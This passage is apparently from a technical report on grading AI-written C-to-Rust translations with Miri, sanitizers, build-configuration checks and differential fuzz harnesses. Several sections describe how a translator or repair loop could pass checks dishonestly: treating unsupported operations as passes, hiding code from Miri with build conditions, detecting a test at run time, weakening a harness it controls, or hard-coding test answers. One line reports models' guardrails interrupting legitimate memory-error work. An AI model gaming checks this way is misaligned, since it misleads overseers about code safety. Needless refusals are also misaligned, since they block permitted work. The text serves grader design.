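The test stores the text and its terminating zero in a block of exactly five bytes. The function returns 24, so a normal test run passes. AddressSanitizer also reports no error, because the program never reads the sixth byte. Miri reports an error as soon as the wrapper creates the slice, because a Rust slice must refer entirely to valid memory.

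The outcome depends on the buffer that the test supplies:

| Buffer | Normal run | AddressSanitizer | Miri |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1,23` and a zero, in 5 bytes | 24 | no error | error |
| `1,23` and a zero, at the start of 8,192 bytes | 24 | no error | no error |
| `1,23` without a zero, in 4 bytes | unpredictable | error | error |

With the 8,192-byte buffer, all 4,096 bytes of the slice exist, so there is no error to detect. Test programs often use one large buffer for every input, which would hide this bug even from Miri. A grader should give each input its own block of memory, exactly the size of that input.

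The unterminated buffer can't show whether the wrapper is correct. Even a correct wrapper that uses `CStr::from_ptr` reads past the end of the buffer while looking for the zero, so both tools report an error. The test is at fault, because the C function requires a terminated string. A Miri report is a strong reason to reject a translation only if the test used the function as its C interface allows.

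The grader has to write these tests in Rust. TRACTOR's library harness loads a compiled library, which Miri can't execute. Okhravi and colleagues mention Miri only in a footnote and don't list Miri or sanitizer runs among TRACTOR's scoring steps.

### Code that the tests don't reach

Miri and sanitizers check only the code that a test executes. *Yuga* (2023), which presents a tool for finding functions with incorrectly declared lifetimes, reports a test of Miri on 27 artificial bugs. Miri detected all 27 when the researchers supplied code that triggered the bug, and none when they didn't.

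Measuring coverage helps a grader find unsafe code that no test has run, but Miri can still miss a fault in code that a test does run. `sum_csv` creates the faulty slice in all three tests in the table, yet Miri reports no error in one of them.

Miri can miss errors in programs with several threads because it tries only one order of events per run. In one example from Jung and colleagues, it found a data race in about 90% of runs with different random seeds. It found a subtler error in only about 25%. Miri can try many seeds automatically, though this multiplies the running time. TRACTOR's first two batteries exclude parallel execution, so a grader could leave out ThreadSanitizer and repeated seeds for those programs.

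### Scoring unsupported operations

Miri can't interpret compiled C, so its developers write substitutes for common system functions, including those for basic file access, threads, clocks and memory allocation. As of Jung and colleagues' paper, the substitutes did not cover network sockets. The developers don't expect to ever write substitutes for many C libraries that Rust programs use, such as OpenSSL and SQLite. If a program calls a function without a substitute, Miri reports an unsupported operation and stops.

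An experimental mode lets Miri call compiled C code, but Jung notes in a 2025 post that Miri does not check this code for undefined behavior. A grader should not treat a pass in this mode as evidence that the C code is free of undefined behavior.

If the grader counts an unsupported operation as a pass, a wrapper for `sum_csv` could call an unsupported function just before it creates the false slice, and Miri would stop before reaching the error. A repair loop could accidentally keep such a call because that version passes.

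Skipping such tests creates a similar incentive. If Miri stops early in nine of ten tests and completes the tenth without an error, the translation has a perfect pass rate based on one test.

Treating unsupported operations as failures removes the reward for using them but also rejects good translations. More than a fifth of the crates in Jung and colleagues' evaluation used something that Miri didn't support. Translators might also avoid system functions that the C program legitimately used, or add substitute code that runs only under Miri.

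It is better to record these tests as unchecked and require other evidence for the unsafe code they were meant to cover:

1. If the call leads to C code that the translation isn't allowed to contain, reject the translation.
2. If it leads to a permitted system function, run the same test with AddressSanitizer. Then write a smaller Miri test that reaches the wrapper's unsafe code without making the call.
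3. If Miri still can't check some of the wrapper's unsafe code, have someone review it.

Timeouts need the same treatment, because a translation could otherwise avoid the check by being slow.

Tests that Miri doesn't support can hide errors. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) presents CapsLock, an experimental processor design that enforces the core of Rust's aliasing rules. The researchers used it to run 10,478 tests from published crates that Miri had reported as unsupported, and found eight previously unknown violations. When they reproduced the relevant code entirely in Rust, Miri also detected the violations. Eight is a small number, but a newly generated wrapper may well be worse than these published crates.

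### Crustify

Crustify, a system by Momeu and colleagues, keeps a C library and uses AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, to write a safe Rust interface to it instead of translating the C. The risky code is at the boundary between the languages, as it is in the C wrapper of a translated library, so the results are a useful guide to what Miri and sanitizers can find there.

The researchers used Crustify on parts of libgit2 and the video library ffmpeg. One group of agents wrote the interface and its tests, and ran the tests with AddressSanitizer, ThreadSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. A second group reviewed the code for further errors. Miri ran during each round of review. BorrowSanitizer was the slowest tool, so it ran less often, on the whole project.

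Miri could run only 598 of the 2,064 libgit2 tests and 700 of the 2,694 ffmpeg tests, because the others called C code. Every test it could run passed. A grader that counted unsupported tests as passes would have reported a perfect result after checking less than 30% of the tests.

The reviewing agents found 8 defects in the libgit2 interface and 13 in the ffmpeg one that could cause undefined behavior. The first group's tests already covered about 97% and 98% of the Rust code, so the reviewers mostly had to find unusual inputs rather than unexecuted lines. In one case, safe Rust code could add a SHA-256 identifier to a repository that used shorter SHA-1 identifiers, which made the C code write past the end of a buffer.

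Momeu and colleagues also ran the reviewing agents on part of git2-rs, an established, hand-written Rust interface to libgit2. In 1.4 hours, at a cost of $44, the agents found 25 defects that safe code could trigger. AddressSanitizer or UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer confirmed 15 of them, ThreadSanitizer 4, BorrowSanitizer 4 and Miri 2. Miri's small share is unsurprising because git2-rs constantly calls C. Miri would probably do better on a translation whose only contact with C is a thin wrapper.

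Safety guardrails can interfere when agents write such tests. The researchers stopped using GPT models because the models' guardrails kept interrupting work on memory errors.

### ENCRUST

Momeu and colleagues know of no earlier C-to-Rust project that applied this combination of tools to translated code. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, April 2026) shows what an acceptance check can miss without these tools. The translator starts from C2Rust's output and has GPT-4o split each function into a safe inner function and a wrapper that accepts the original raw pointers. It keeps the new version if the whole program compiles and passes its tests, and later removes most of the wrappers.

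ENCRUST translated 15 programs with about 198,000 lines of C. The translations passed every test and had 37.8% fewer unsafe lines than C2Rust's, but the tests exercised only 945 of the 2,366 functions. The acceptance check included neither Miri nor a sanitizer.

Some of ENCRUST's instructions to the model concern errors that a sanitizer could catch. When the model writes a safe version of a C data structure, it must copy the data instead of taking ownership of it. Otherwise, Rust could release memory that untranslated code still uses. Sim and colleagues expect tests to reveal most violations, though they acknowledge that untested code may hide some. Code with a violation may also pass its tests, because released memory often keeps its old contents for a while. AddressSanitizer would report the first access to the released memory.

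ENCRUST can also produce a false length like the one in the `sum_csv` wrapper. If the model can't tell from the C code how long an array is, it chooses a fixed length and marks it with a comment. The generated code copies that many elements. If the length is too large, the copy reads past the end of the array, which AddressSanitizer can detect. If it is too small, the translation loses data without a memory error, and only a comparison with the C program's behavior can expose the mistake.

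## Code that behaves differently when it is being checked

A clean run under Miri or a sanitizer is evidence about the code that ran, which may differ from the released program. Rust source can contain several versions of the same function, and the compiler chooses between them based on the build configuration.

### Conditional compilation

Rust's *Conditional compilation* describes four ways to make code depend on the build. The `cfg` attribute keeps or removes an item such as a function, and `cfg_attr` keeps or removes another attribute. The `cfg!` macro becomes `true` or `false`, and `cfg_select!` picks one of several pieces of code. If a `cfg` condition is false, the compiler removes the code before it applies lints such as `unsafe_code`.

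A crate can't set these conditions from its own source. The compiler, a tool or a build script sets them. Many have nothing to do with testing, such as the one that separates Windows code from Linux code, but some reveal that a check is under way:

| Condition | When it is true | Ordinary use | What a check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `miri` | Miri is running the code | skip slow or unsupported tests | code that Miri never sees |
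| `fuzzing` | cargo-fuzz built the program | skip steps that block random inputs | the skipped steps |
| `test` | the compiler is building the crate's own tests | include unit tests | a function with a special test version |
| `sanitize` | a sanitizer is on | avoid code that confuses the sanitizer | the avoided code |
| `debug_assertions` | by default, the build is unoptimized | run expensive internal checks | a release build without those checks |
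| `clippy` | Clippy is running | silence a false alarm | real findings |
| `feature = "..."` | someone turned on a Cargo feature | make part of a crate optional | code behind features that the grader left off |

The fuzzing tool cargo-fuzz sets the `fuzzing` configuration flag for every crate in the dependency tree. Its developers, rust-fuzz, give the example of using it to switch off cryptographic signature verification, which random inputs would almost never pass. If a translation of SPHINCS+ did this, fuzzing would not show whether it rejects forged signatures.

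Skipping a test is usually less serious than replacing code. In *Ignore some tests that are slow in MIRI*, fitzgen (2024) proposed skipping some tests of the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime in Miri runs. Miri then covers less, but the code it does check is unchanged.

An innocent example is the hash-map crate hashbrown, which runs different code under Miri. On x86 processors, it normally uses SSE2 instructions to search 16 slots at once, but under Miri it uses a more general version. A clean Miri run therefore leaves the SSE2 code unchecked. Rust's standard hash map is built on hashbrown, so this difference can affect a translation with no dependencies of its own.

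A repair loop could also hide a function from Miri instead of fixing an error that Miri reported in it. The report would disappear, and a grader that only counts errors would record an improvement.

Test scripts can also change a project. One script in a Firefox crate (KDAB hosts a searchable copy) removes the benchmarking crate `criterion` from the manifest before sanitizer runs, because it doesn't build with two of the sanitizers. This is harmless, but a similar script could remove a dependency that the shipped program uses, so a grader should run its own scripts rather than the submission's.

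### A safety attribute that applies only in some builds

The `cfg_attr` attribute can make a ban on unsafe code conditional:

```rust
#![cfg_attr(not(feature = "simd"), forbid(unsafe_code))]
```

This line forbids unsafe code unless someone turns on the `simd` feature. It is reasonable in a crate that offers an optional, faster version written with unsafe code. But a grader that searches for `forbid(unsafe_code)` will find it, and the default build will pass, even if the shipped program turns the feature on.

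If the condition were `debug_assertions`, the ban on unsafe code would apply in a default debug build but not in the release build. The fix is again to pass the compiler flag `-F unsafe_code` when building the configuration that will ship.

### Integer overflow in debug and release builds

The most common difference between builds needs no condition in the source: plain arithmetic that overflows panics in a default debug build and wraps in a default release build. Rust's *Profiles* gives the default settings, and Cargo's source code, in Rust's *profiles.rs*, still had them in early December 2026:

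| Setting | `cargo build` and `cargo test` | `cargo build --release` |
|---|---|---|
| overflow checks | on | off |
| debug assertions | on | off |
| optimization level | 0 | 3 |

Someone who runs `cargo test` and then ships a release build has therefore tested a different program. Suppose a translator writes `sum_csv` with plain `+` and `*` instead of the `wrapping_` methods. The largest number that a `u32` can hold is 4,294,967,295, so two of these inputs overflow:

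| Input | C | Plain arithmetic, debug | Plain arithmetic, release | `wrapping_` methods, either build |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `3,14,25` | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| `4294967295,1` | 0 | panic | 0 | 0 |
| `4294967296` | 0 | panic | 0 | 0 |

Here the release build matches the C code, and the problem appears only in a debug run. The plain version is still fragile because turning on overflow checks changes its behavior.

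A faulty translation can also pass if the tests run only on a debug build. Suppose the C version stops with an error when the total grows too large, and the translator leaves out that check, relying on Rust to panic on overflow. Given the input `4294967295,1`, the debug build stops as the C version does, but the release build returns 0.

Wang and colleagues tried known exploits for the original C interpreters on Reboot's translations. In one translation, an integer overflow listed as CVE-2016-9108 caused a panic in debug mode but wrapped silently in release mode. Wrapping is defined behavior in safe Rust, so it can't corrupt memory by itself, but the program continues with a wrong number.

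In an unsafe wrapper, an integer overflow that panics in a debug build can cause undefined behavior in a release build. Suppose a wrapper receives a buffer's length, including the terminating zero, and subtracts one before creating a slice. If a caller passes 0, the debug build panics. In a 64-bit release build, the length wraps to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and creating the slice is undefined behavior. Miri uses debug settings by default, so it stops at the panic and never reaches the slice. A second Miri run with overflow checks off would report the memory error.

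Debug assertions cause a similar problem. C's `assert` is active unless the build defines `NDEBUG`, but Rust's `debug_assert!` does nothing in a default release build. A translator that replaces `assert` with `debug_assert!` may drop a check that the shipped C program performed.

Turning on overflow checks in the release build would make the two builds handle overflow the same way. In GNOME's *Turn on overflow checks in release mode?*, a developer suggests trying this and asks whether it would slow everything down. *SafeTrans* warns of a significant slowdown in programs that do a lot of calculation. The translator would also have to use `wrapping_` methods wherever the C code wraps on purpose, as many hash functions do.

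The grader should record the compiler flags for each crate, because "debug" and "release" don't fully describe a build. For example, a root manifest can switch off overflow checks for a single package. Tests built by Cargo also ignore the `panic` setting, so a program that ships with panics set to end the process immediately may recover from a panic in `cargo test` but not in use.

### Detection while the program runs

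Even when the tested and shipped files are identical, a program can behave differently during a test. Cargo sets environment variables when it runs tests, sanitizers slow a program down, and a fuzzer may call one function thousands of times in the same process. A translation could detect any of these and run different code.

A ban on reading environment variables would reject faithful translations. In Battery 02, Okhravi and colleagues include programs that read their configuration this way, and TRACTOR's test vectors can set the variables. A better rule would allow only the variables that the C version reads.

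Comparing system calls won't enforce this rule. Linux places the environment in a program's memory when it starts, so the program can read a variable without a system call. Reading the clock usually doesn't need one either. Clippy can report direct uses of functions such as `std::env::var` and `Instant::now`, and a reviewer can compare them with the C source.

The grader can also remove the clues by running the program without Cargo, in an environment like the one where it will be used. The grader can repeat some tests with a different date, folder name or order of inputs. These variations catch only the conditions they trigger, so a program that changes its behavior on one particular future date would probably pass.

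### Testing the file that will ship

For tests that compare outputs, the grader can avoid differences between builds by testing the exact file that will ship. TRACTOR's tools already run their test vectors on a compiled executable or shared library, so the grader can build that file once, record its hash, test it and release it unchanged. Hassnain likewise recommends releasing exactly what the check accepted.

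For unit tests, `cargo test` does not test the same build that is released, because it compiles a separate test program with the `test` condition on. Tests in a separate crate are better because Cargo then builds the library without that condition, but the build profile may still differ from the one used for release.

Testing the shipped file prevents special code for Miri, fuzzing or unit tests from affecting the output tests, but the program can still detect at run time that it is being tested. The tests also cover only one build configuration, while Rust libraries usually ship as source code, so their users choose the profile and features.

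### Listing or rejecting build conditions

Most translations need few build conditions, so a grader can keep a short list of permitted ones. The list could include `test` for modules that contain only tests, and features or platforms that match options in the C build. The grader can reject conditions on `miri`, `fuzzing`, `sanitize`, `clippy` and `debug_assertions` in the translation's own crates.

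The scan has to cover both the original source and the macro-expanded code, because expansion removes code whose condition is false. It should look for all four forms of conditional compilation and for `debug_assert!`. Build scripts need to stay banned, because one could set a condition with a harmless name, such as `fast`, only during a check.

The compiler's lint for unexpected conditions is meant to catch misspelled names and accepts a list of known ones, so it can't be relied on to find code that behaves differently when it is being checked. According to Rust's *Checking conditional configurations*, the list in August 2026 included `miri`, `clippy`, `debug_assertions` and `sanitize`. It did not include `fuzzing`, but a project can declare that name as expected. The lint also isn't guaranteed to check conditions inside code that the compiler has already removed.

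Rust's *cfg_sanitize* describes the sanitizer condition as an unstable feature, so stable compilers reject code that uses it. This offers limited protection, because sanitizer runs need a nightly compiler and a crate can be written to request the feature only in certain builds. The grader should therefore also reject requests for unstable features.

Even a complete ban on conditional compilation in the translation's own code leaves conditions in dependencies and the standard library, such as those in hashbrown. It misses integer overflow, because `total + number` can behave differently in debug and release builds although the source is the same. The ban also doesn't stop code from detecting at run time that it is being checked.

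### Comparing code and outputs across builds

If some conditions are necessary, the grader can expand the source in each configuration and compare the results. A function that exists only under Miri, or a `cfg!` that changes from `true` to `false`, will show up as a difference. The grader should also expand the approved dependencies and record their known differences, so that a reviewer only needs to examine new ones.

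This comparison also misses overflow, since the compiler adds the overflow checks after expansion. To find overflow, the grader has to run every test in both debug and release builds and compare each result with the C. For `sum_csv`, the tests must include totals above 4,294,967,295, or both builds of the plain version will appear correct.

Running both builds takes longer, but it can also show how much a result depends on the build profile. When Hassnain re-ran 88 cases that had crashed or given wrong output, this time in the other profile, 86 still differed from the C, so the build settings did not cause most of the errors.

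The original C can also behave differently between builds. Hassnain counted a difference between the C and the Rust as a defect only if the C gave the same result at three optimization levels. Comparing the C results across levels can expose reads of uninitialized memory that AddressSanitizer misses. If those results disagree, the grader should not use that input to judge the Rust.

Debug and release builds do not normally set `fuzzing` or `miri`, so comparing only those two builds would miss code that depends on either flag. The grader can make another ordinary build with `--cfg fuzzing` or `--cfg miri` and compare its outputs with those of the shipped file. This can reveal outputs that differ on the tested inputs, but not a memory error that leaves the output unchanged.

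### Connecting Miri and fuzzing to the shipped binary

Miri interprets MIR, so it can't run the shipped binary, which contains the machine code the compiler generated from MIR. Instrumented fuzzing needs a special build because the compiler has to insert code that records which parts of the program each input reaches. The fuzzer uses these records to choose new inputs. Sanitizers also need extra code in the program, and Rust's documentation includes instructions for rebuilding the standard library with it.

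Fuzzing builds can also differ from the shipped program. According to Trail of Bits' *cargo-fuzz*, the tool needs a nightly compiler and sets compiler flags automatically. Google's *Integrating a Rust project*, a guide for its OSS-Fuzz service, describes taking the fuzz programs from the release folder but suggests turning on debug assertions, a combination that matches neither of Cargo's default builds.

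A grader can check whether these results hold for the shipped binary, which is built without the `fuzzing` condition, by replaying the fuzzer's saved inputs on it and comparing its outputs with those of the C program. The grader can also run the binary under Valgrind's Memcheck tool, which detects many invalid memory accesses in ordinary executables but can't check Rust's aliasing rules or types. TRACTOR already uses a different Valgrind tool to measure memory use.

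Where Miri uses replacement code, another tool may be able to test the original. AddressSanitizer can run hashbrown's SSE2 code, for example, because only the `miri` condition switches it off.

Formal proofs can cover inputs that no test tries, but like tests, they apply to a particular form of the program. *RustyDL* (2026) presents a method for proving properties of Rust code under debug rules, which requires showing that additions never overflow. Showing this also helps with the release build, because arithmetic that never overflows gives the same result in both builds. Such a proof would fail for the plain version of `sum_csv` unless its inputs were limited.

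R2C2, the tool in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026), compares the C and Rust programs in LLVM IR, the form that LLVM turns into machine code. It tries to prove that they agree or find an input on which they differ. In one example, the Rust code converts the smallest possible `int` into an enormous size and panics when it tries to create a vector that large.

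The LLVM IR of a debug build contains overflow checks that the release version lacks, so the grader should give R2C2 the IR from the build that will ship. A proof about that IR would account for its build conditions and overflow settings, but not for errors LLVM introduces when generating machine code.

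## Who writes the fuzz harness, and what happens when the interface changes

A fuzz harness runs the original C and the translation on many generated inputs and compares the results. The harness calls the translated functions, so it depends on their parameter and return types. Good Rust code often uses different types from the C, so someone has to adapt the harness. If the AI that wrote the translation also adapts the harness, it controls the test of its own work.

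### How differential fuzzing works

A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the compiler inserts code that records which branches each input reaches. The fuzzer starts with a few example inputs, makes small random changes to them, and keeps any changed input that reaches a new branch so it can change that input further. With `sum_csv`, it would keep the first input that contained a comma, because that input reaches the code that adds a number to the total.

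An ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes. Differential fuzzing runs two versions of a program on each input and also reports any difference in their results. hsivonen.fi's *Using cargo-fuzz to Transfer Code Review of Simple Safe Code* describes a fuzz harness for a library with many functions. The first byte of each input selects a function, and the remaining bytes become its argument. The harness calls a simple and a complex version of that function, and reports a bug if the outputs differ, the code panics, or AddressSanitizer detects an invalid memory access.

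A harness for the safe core of the running example can look like this:

```rust
#![no_main]

use libfuzzer_sys::fuzz_target;
use std::ffi::{c_char, CString};
use sum_csv_core::sum_bytes;

unsafe extern "C" {
    // The original C function, renamed to avoid a clash.
    fn sum_csv_original(buf: *const c_char) -> u32;
}

fuzz_target!(|data: &[u8]| {
    // A C string ends at the first zero byte.
    let end = data.iter().position(|&b| b == 0).unwrap_or(data.len());
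    let text = CString::new(&data[..end]).unwrap();

    let expected = unsafe { sum_csv_original(text.as_ptr()) };
    let actual = sum_bytes(text.as_bytes());
    assert_eq!(actual, expected);
});
```

`CString::new` copies the text and adds the terminating zero that the C function needs, while the Rust function receives the same text as a slice. The grader owns the harness file, so the translation's bans on unsafe code and extern blocks don't apply to it. The harness runs both functions in one process for speed, so the grader should replay the fuzzer's saved inputs in separate processes for the final verdict.

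Coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward every kind of error. The C version of `sum_csv` has no branch for a total that grows too large, so the fuzzer gets no signal as its inputs approach an overflow. The grader should therefore include `4294967295,1` in the starting inputs. It should also collect coverage from both the C and the Rust, since a translation may contain a special case that the C lacks.

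The example uses libFuzzer, the engine behind cargo-fuzz. According to Trail of Bits' *Extending Ruzzy with LibAFL* (2026), libFuzzer is in maintenance mode, and interest has moved to LibAFL, an engine written in Rust. LibAFL has a compatibility layer for libFuzzer, so changing engines should not require a new harness.

#### A parser from the Linux kernel

Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, applied differential fuzzing to a Linux parser for the data that USB cameras send to describe themselves. Klaus's team at Runtime Verification, a software verification company, copied the C code unchanged into a standalone library and rewrote it in safe Rust behind the same C ABI. The harness gave each input to both versions and compared the output structures field by field. After the team resolved a mismatch, the fuzzer found no differences in 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the edges (possible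 jumps between blocks of code).

At least one mismatch arose because the team had compiled the extracted C without a flag that the kernel's build uses to make signed overflow wrap. Rebuilding with the kernel's flags removed the mismatch. A grader should build the oracle with the original project's compiler flags, or it may reject good translations.

The calculation behind this mismatch also contained a real error. For some inputs, it produced a buffer size far too small, sometimes zero. With the right flags, the C and Rust versions gave the same wrong number, so the fuzzer found no difference. The team noticed the error only when it examined the value itself instead of comparing the versions.

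### What happens when the signature changes

A Rust developer could reasonably give `sum_csv` any of these signatures:

```rust
fn sum_csv(text: &[u8]) -> u32
fn sum_csv(text: &str) -> u32
fn sum_csv(text: &str) -> Result<u32, ParseError>
```

A harness written for the first signature won't compile with either of the other two. The grader can either reject those translations, which penalizes a legitimate design choice, or let the translator write or repair the harness.

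If the translator may edit the harness, a repair loop can remove a mismatch by correcting the translation or by weakening the comparison. Weakening it is often easier, and a model may do so while honestly trying to make the code compile. The harness can then lose several things:

- Inputs that it filters out. A `&str` can hold only valid UTF-8 text, but the C function accepts any bytes before the terminating zero. A harness might skip all other inputs, which would exclude most random byte strings.
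- Outputs that it doesn't compare, such as data that the C function writes through a pointer.
- Errors that it treats as equal to a valid result. With the third signature, a harness might convert every error to 0. It would then accept a translation that rejects an empty string, for which the C returns 0.
- Functions that it never calls. A harness for a large library might test only the functions with simple arguments.

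A harness with any of these faults can still compile, run millions of inputs and report no mismatch.

*RustAssure* (2025) addresses the second problem by comparing explicit return values and implicit ones, which are data that a function passes back without returning directly. It runs the C and Rust versions symbolically, treating their inputs as unknowns and working out an expression for each output. It can then report which outputs differ and how.

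Converting data between C and Rust causes errors even when nobody weakens the test. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half the errors in Flourine, an earlier translator, came from problems converting C and Rust data to a common format for fuzzing.

### Keeping the C interface

One solution is to require every translation to keep the C ABI, as TRACTOR does for libraries. The grader can then write one harness before translation starts and use it for every translator, because the harness calls `sum_csv` with a raw pointer however the Rust library is implemented internally.

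This leaves the translator free to redesign the internal functions, but each exported function that receives a raw pointer needs an unsafe wrapper. The harness tests the wrappers along with the internal functions, which is an advantage if C programs will use the library. If the library will be used only from Rust, the wrappers exist only for the test.

Requiring internal functions to have C signatures as well makes the Rust much more like C. ENCRUST does this temporarily so that it can replace one function at a time without breaking the program. On seven GNU coreutils programs, Sim and colleagues report that moving the logic into safe inner functions reduced raw-pointer dereferences by 55% and unsafe type casts by 60% compared with C2Rust's output.

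### Fixed Rust interfaces in CRUST-Bench

People can instead design a safe Rust interface in advance and require every translator to use it. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 100 C projects from GitHub, which average 958 lines. Four of the researchers wrote the Rust types and function signatures by hand, leaving each function body as `unimplemented!()`. They then adapted the projects' C tests to call the Rust functions.

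A translation succeeds if it follows the interface, compiles and passes all the tests. To check that the interfaces were usable, the researchers implemented 20 of the projects themselves, and their versions passed all the tests.

This design gives the translator wide freedom to write idiomatic code and needs no unsafe wrappers. More than half of the 3,085 interface functions take references, so the translator can see who owns the data. The main drawback is the human work, which takes about an hour and a half per project. If the time per line stayed the same for larger projects, writing an interface for the 100,000 lines of libgit2 would take around 160 hours.

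The interface's designers can also make mistakes or impose awkward choices. In the benchmark's B-tree example, one function takes both a vector of bytes and its length, although a Rust vector already stores its length. *&inator* (2026), which presents a tool for generating Rust interfaces, finds the hand-written ones largely the same as its own but describes several departures from the C:

- In a text-padding library called leftpad, the Rust interface leaves out the parameter `dest_sz`.
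- In a library for red-black trees, every pointer to a node becomes the same type with shared ownership, even where a more precise type would do.
- In the amp library, some functions use `&str` where the C semantics call for a separate copy of the data.

The amp interface also rules out input that isn't valid UTF-8, so tests that use it can't check how a translation handles such input. A human-written interface can therefore filter inputs just as a translator's harness can.

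CRUST-Bench has two other weaknesses as an acceptance check. Khatry and colleagues give the models the tests along with the C code, so a translation could hard-code the expected answers. The prompt discourages unsafe code, but a translation that uses it may still build. A grader can fix both problems by setting the compiler to reject unsafe code and using the C program to generate held-out tests for the same interface.

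In the original 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 had the best result, passing 48 of the 100 projects after three rounds of repair, compared with 19 without repair. The same tests were used to give feedback during repair and to score the result.

Newer results cover only parts of the benchmark. In April 2026, Farrukh and colleagues ran the CRUST-Bench repair system with Qwen3-Coder-480B on 24 of the projects, of which eleven compiled and six passed their tests. Zhou and colleagues published SACTOR's results for 50 projects in July 2026, but SACTOR designs its own Rust interfaces, so its figures aren't directly comparable. None of these results shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the full benchmark.

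### An interface mapping in SACTOR

SACTOR lets the translator choose the interface but requires it to describe how the new types correspond to the C ones. It works in two stages:

1. A language model translates each function into Rust with the original C interface, using unsafe code where necessary. SACTOR links the result into the remaining C program and runs the project's tests.
2. The model rewrites the function in idiomatic Rust and produces a machine-readable mapping between the old and new interfaces. Ordinary software uses this mapping to generate a C-compatible harness. SACTOR then links the new function into the C program and runs the same tests again.

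The mapping records, for example, whether a C pointer refers to a string, an array or a single value, and where an array's length comes from. For `sum_csv`, it would record `buf` as a C string. If the model instead gave `buf` a fixed length of 4,096, the generated harness would repeat the false-length error described earlier.

For data structures, the generated code converts a value from C to Rust and back, then compares the fields that the mapping marks as comparable. If the mapping omits a field, the translation can lose that field's data and still pass this check. When the generator doesn't support a pattern, a language model fills in the missing conversion, which again gives a model some control over the test.

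The project's own tests are a safeguard because the translator doesn't write them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the result depends on how much of the program these tests cover. They consider fuzzing and symbolic execution impractical for checking real C projects. However, Klaus's parser and Google's rewrite of giflib, described below, show that fuzzing can work well when the C interface is stable.

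The idiomatic stage is also much harder for the model. SACTOR produced complete C-compatible translations for 32 of the 50 CRUST-Bench projects, but fully idiomatic versions for only 8 of those 32. On libogg, a library for the Ogg media format, it translated all 77 functions in the first stage, but 53% with GPT-4o and 78% with GPT-5 in the second.

### Comparing only whole programs

For an executable, the grader can compare output and files without calling any internal function, so the translation can change function signatures and needs no C wrappers.

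Existing test suites can also check a translation. Wang and colleagues ran the Rust translation of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, on 9,853 tests from Test262, a standard JavaScript test suite, and it passed 8,268. The tests needed no changes for Rust because they are JavaScript programs.

Some code is hard to test from outside the program. A parser may reject most random inputs before the rest of the program runs, and a wrong internal result may not affect the output. The separate validation suites that Wang and colleagues wrote for their six interpreters covered 79% of the translated lines on average. Libraries also need a small program to call them, so the question of who writes the harness remains.

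| Approach | Room for idiomatic Rust | Unsafe wrappers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed C ABI | inside the library | usually needed in the translation | someone has to review the wrappers |
| fixed safe Rust interface | within the chosen types | not needed | people have to design and check the interface |
| interface mapping | almost complete | needed only for testing | the mapping can hide errors |
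| whole-program input and output | complete | not needed | internal functions are harder to test |

The fixed ABI is the natural choice for a library that has to replace a C library, because the translation needs C-compatible wrappers anyway. Whole-program comparison suits executables. A hand-written Rust interface makes sense for a library that only Rust programs will use, if the library is small or important enough to justify the work. An interface mapping helps a translator find its own mistakes, but a grader should rely on it only alongside tests that the translator doesn't control.

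### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a widely used C library for GIF images. 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that the engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils used Gemini to translate about 3,000 lines of C. They kept the original function names and other symbols so that existing C code could use the Rust version.

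The engineers compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and required identical images down to the bit. They also ran a fuzzer for six days, or 200 million iterations. When the results differed, Gemini revised the Rust.

The paper does not say whether the engineers or Gemini wrote the harness. This matters less because the C interface was fixed, so revising the Rust gave nobody a reason to change the harness. The real GIF files also came from outside the translation process. But a harness with a fixed interface can still skip inputs or ignore outputs, so anyone who copies this method should decide who owns the harness before translation starts.

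Fuzzing exposed two bugs in the original C. The decompressor handled an edge case incorrectly, and an earlier patch had introduced an out-of-bounds write. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write as CVE-2026-26740, but Google had already replaced the C library in its production systems.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026) rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and places it in `EGifGCBToExtension`, which can overwrite an existing block without checking its size. In giflib, the prefix `EGif` marks functions for writing GIF files, so a harness that only decoded images would probably have missed the flaw, however many files it processed.

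As with the unterminated buffer in `sum_csv`, a gate that allowed no differences from the C code would have rejected the Rust version for avoiding the invalid write.

People still had to correct Gemini's code, especially its handling of pointer ownership, lifetimes and calls between C and Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight. Comparing images is a poor test of ownership because two versions can produce the same picture even if the library should free the memory in one and the caller should free it in the other.

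This review matters more because Google removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding, citing the Rust version's memory safety. The change reduced the longest delays, but it also removed a layer of protection against mistakes in the unsafe code at the C boundary.

### Giving the tests to a separate agent

If people don't have time to write a harness, a grader can have an AI agent that never sees the translation write it. Arvinte and Cornelius at Intel tried this on the 68 libraries in TRACTOR's Battery 02. For each library, they ran an agent using Claude Mythos Preview in an isolated container with a single C project. They asked it to write tests that covered every branch, using only the library's public functions and avoiding undefined behavior.

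The tests covered 88% of branches on average and cost a median of $4.20 per library. When Arvinte and Cornelius used them as feedback during translation, the results were no worse than with tests written by experts.

An agent that has never seen the translation can't tailor its tests to the translation's mistakes, but it may still overlook a kind of input. Since the tests take little effort to write, a grader could have one agent write tests for the translator to use and another write a held-out set.

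### Checking the harness itself

#### Function coverage

The grader can list the public functions in the C header and require the harness to call every one in both versions. Coverage should also show that the safe core runs. The grader should measure what share of inputs the harness discards before the comparison. A high share may be legitimate for a strict file format, but for `sum_csv` it would suggest something like the UTF-8 filter.

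A single branch-coverage threshold for all libraries would be unfair. In two of Intel's libraries, the agent stopped at low coverage because the public functions could not reach any more of the code. The grader should measure the tests' coverage of the original C and investigate if their coverage of the Rust is very different.

#### A locked interface file

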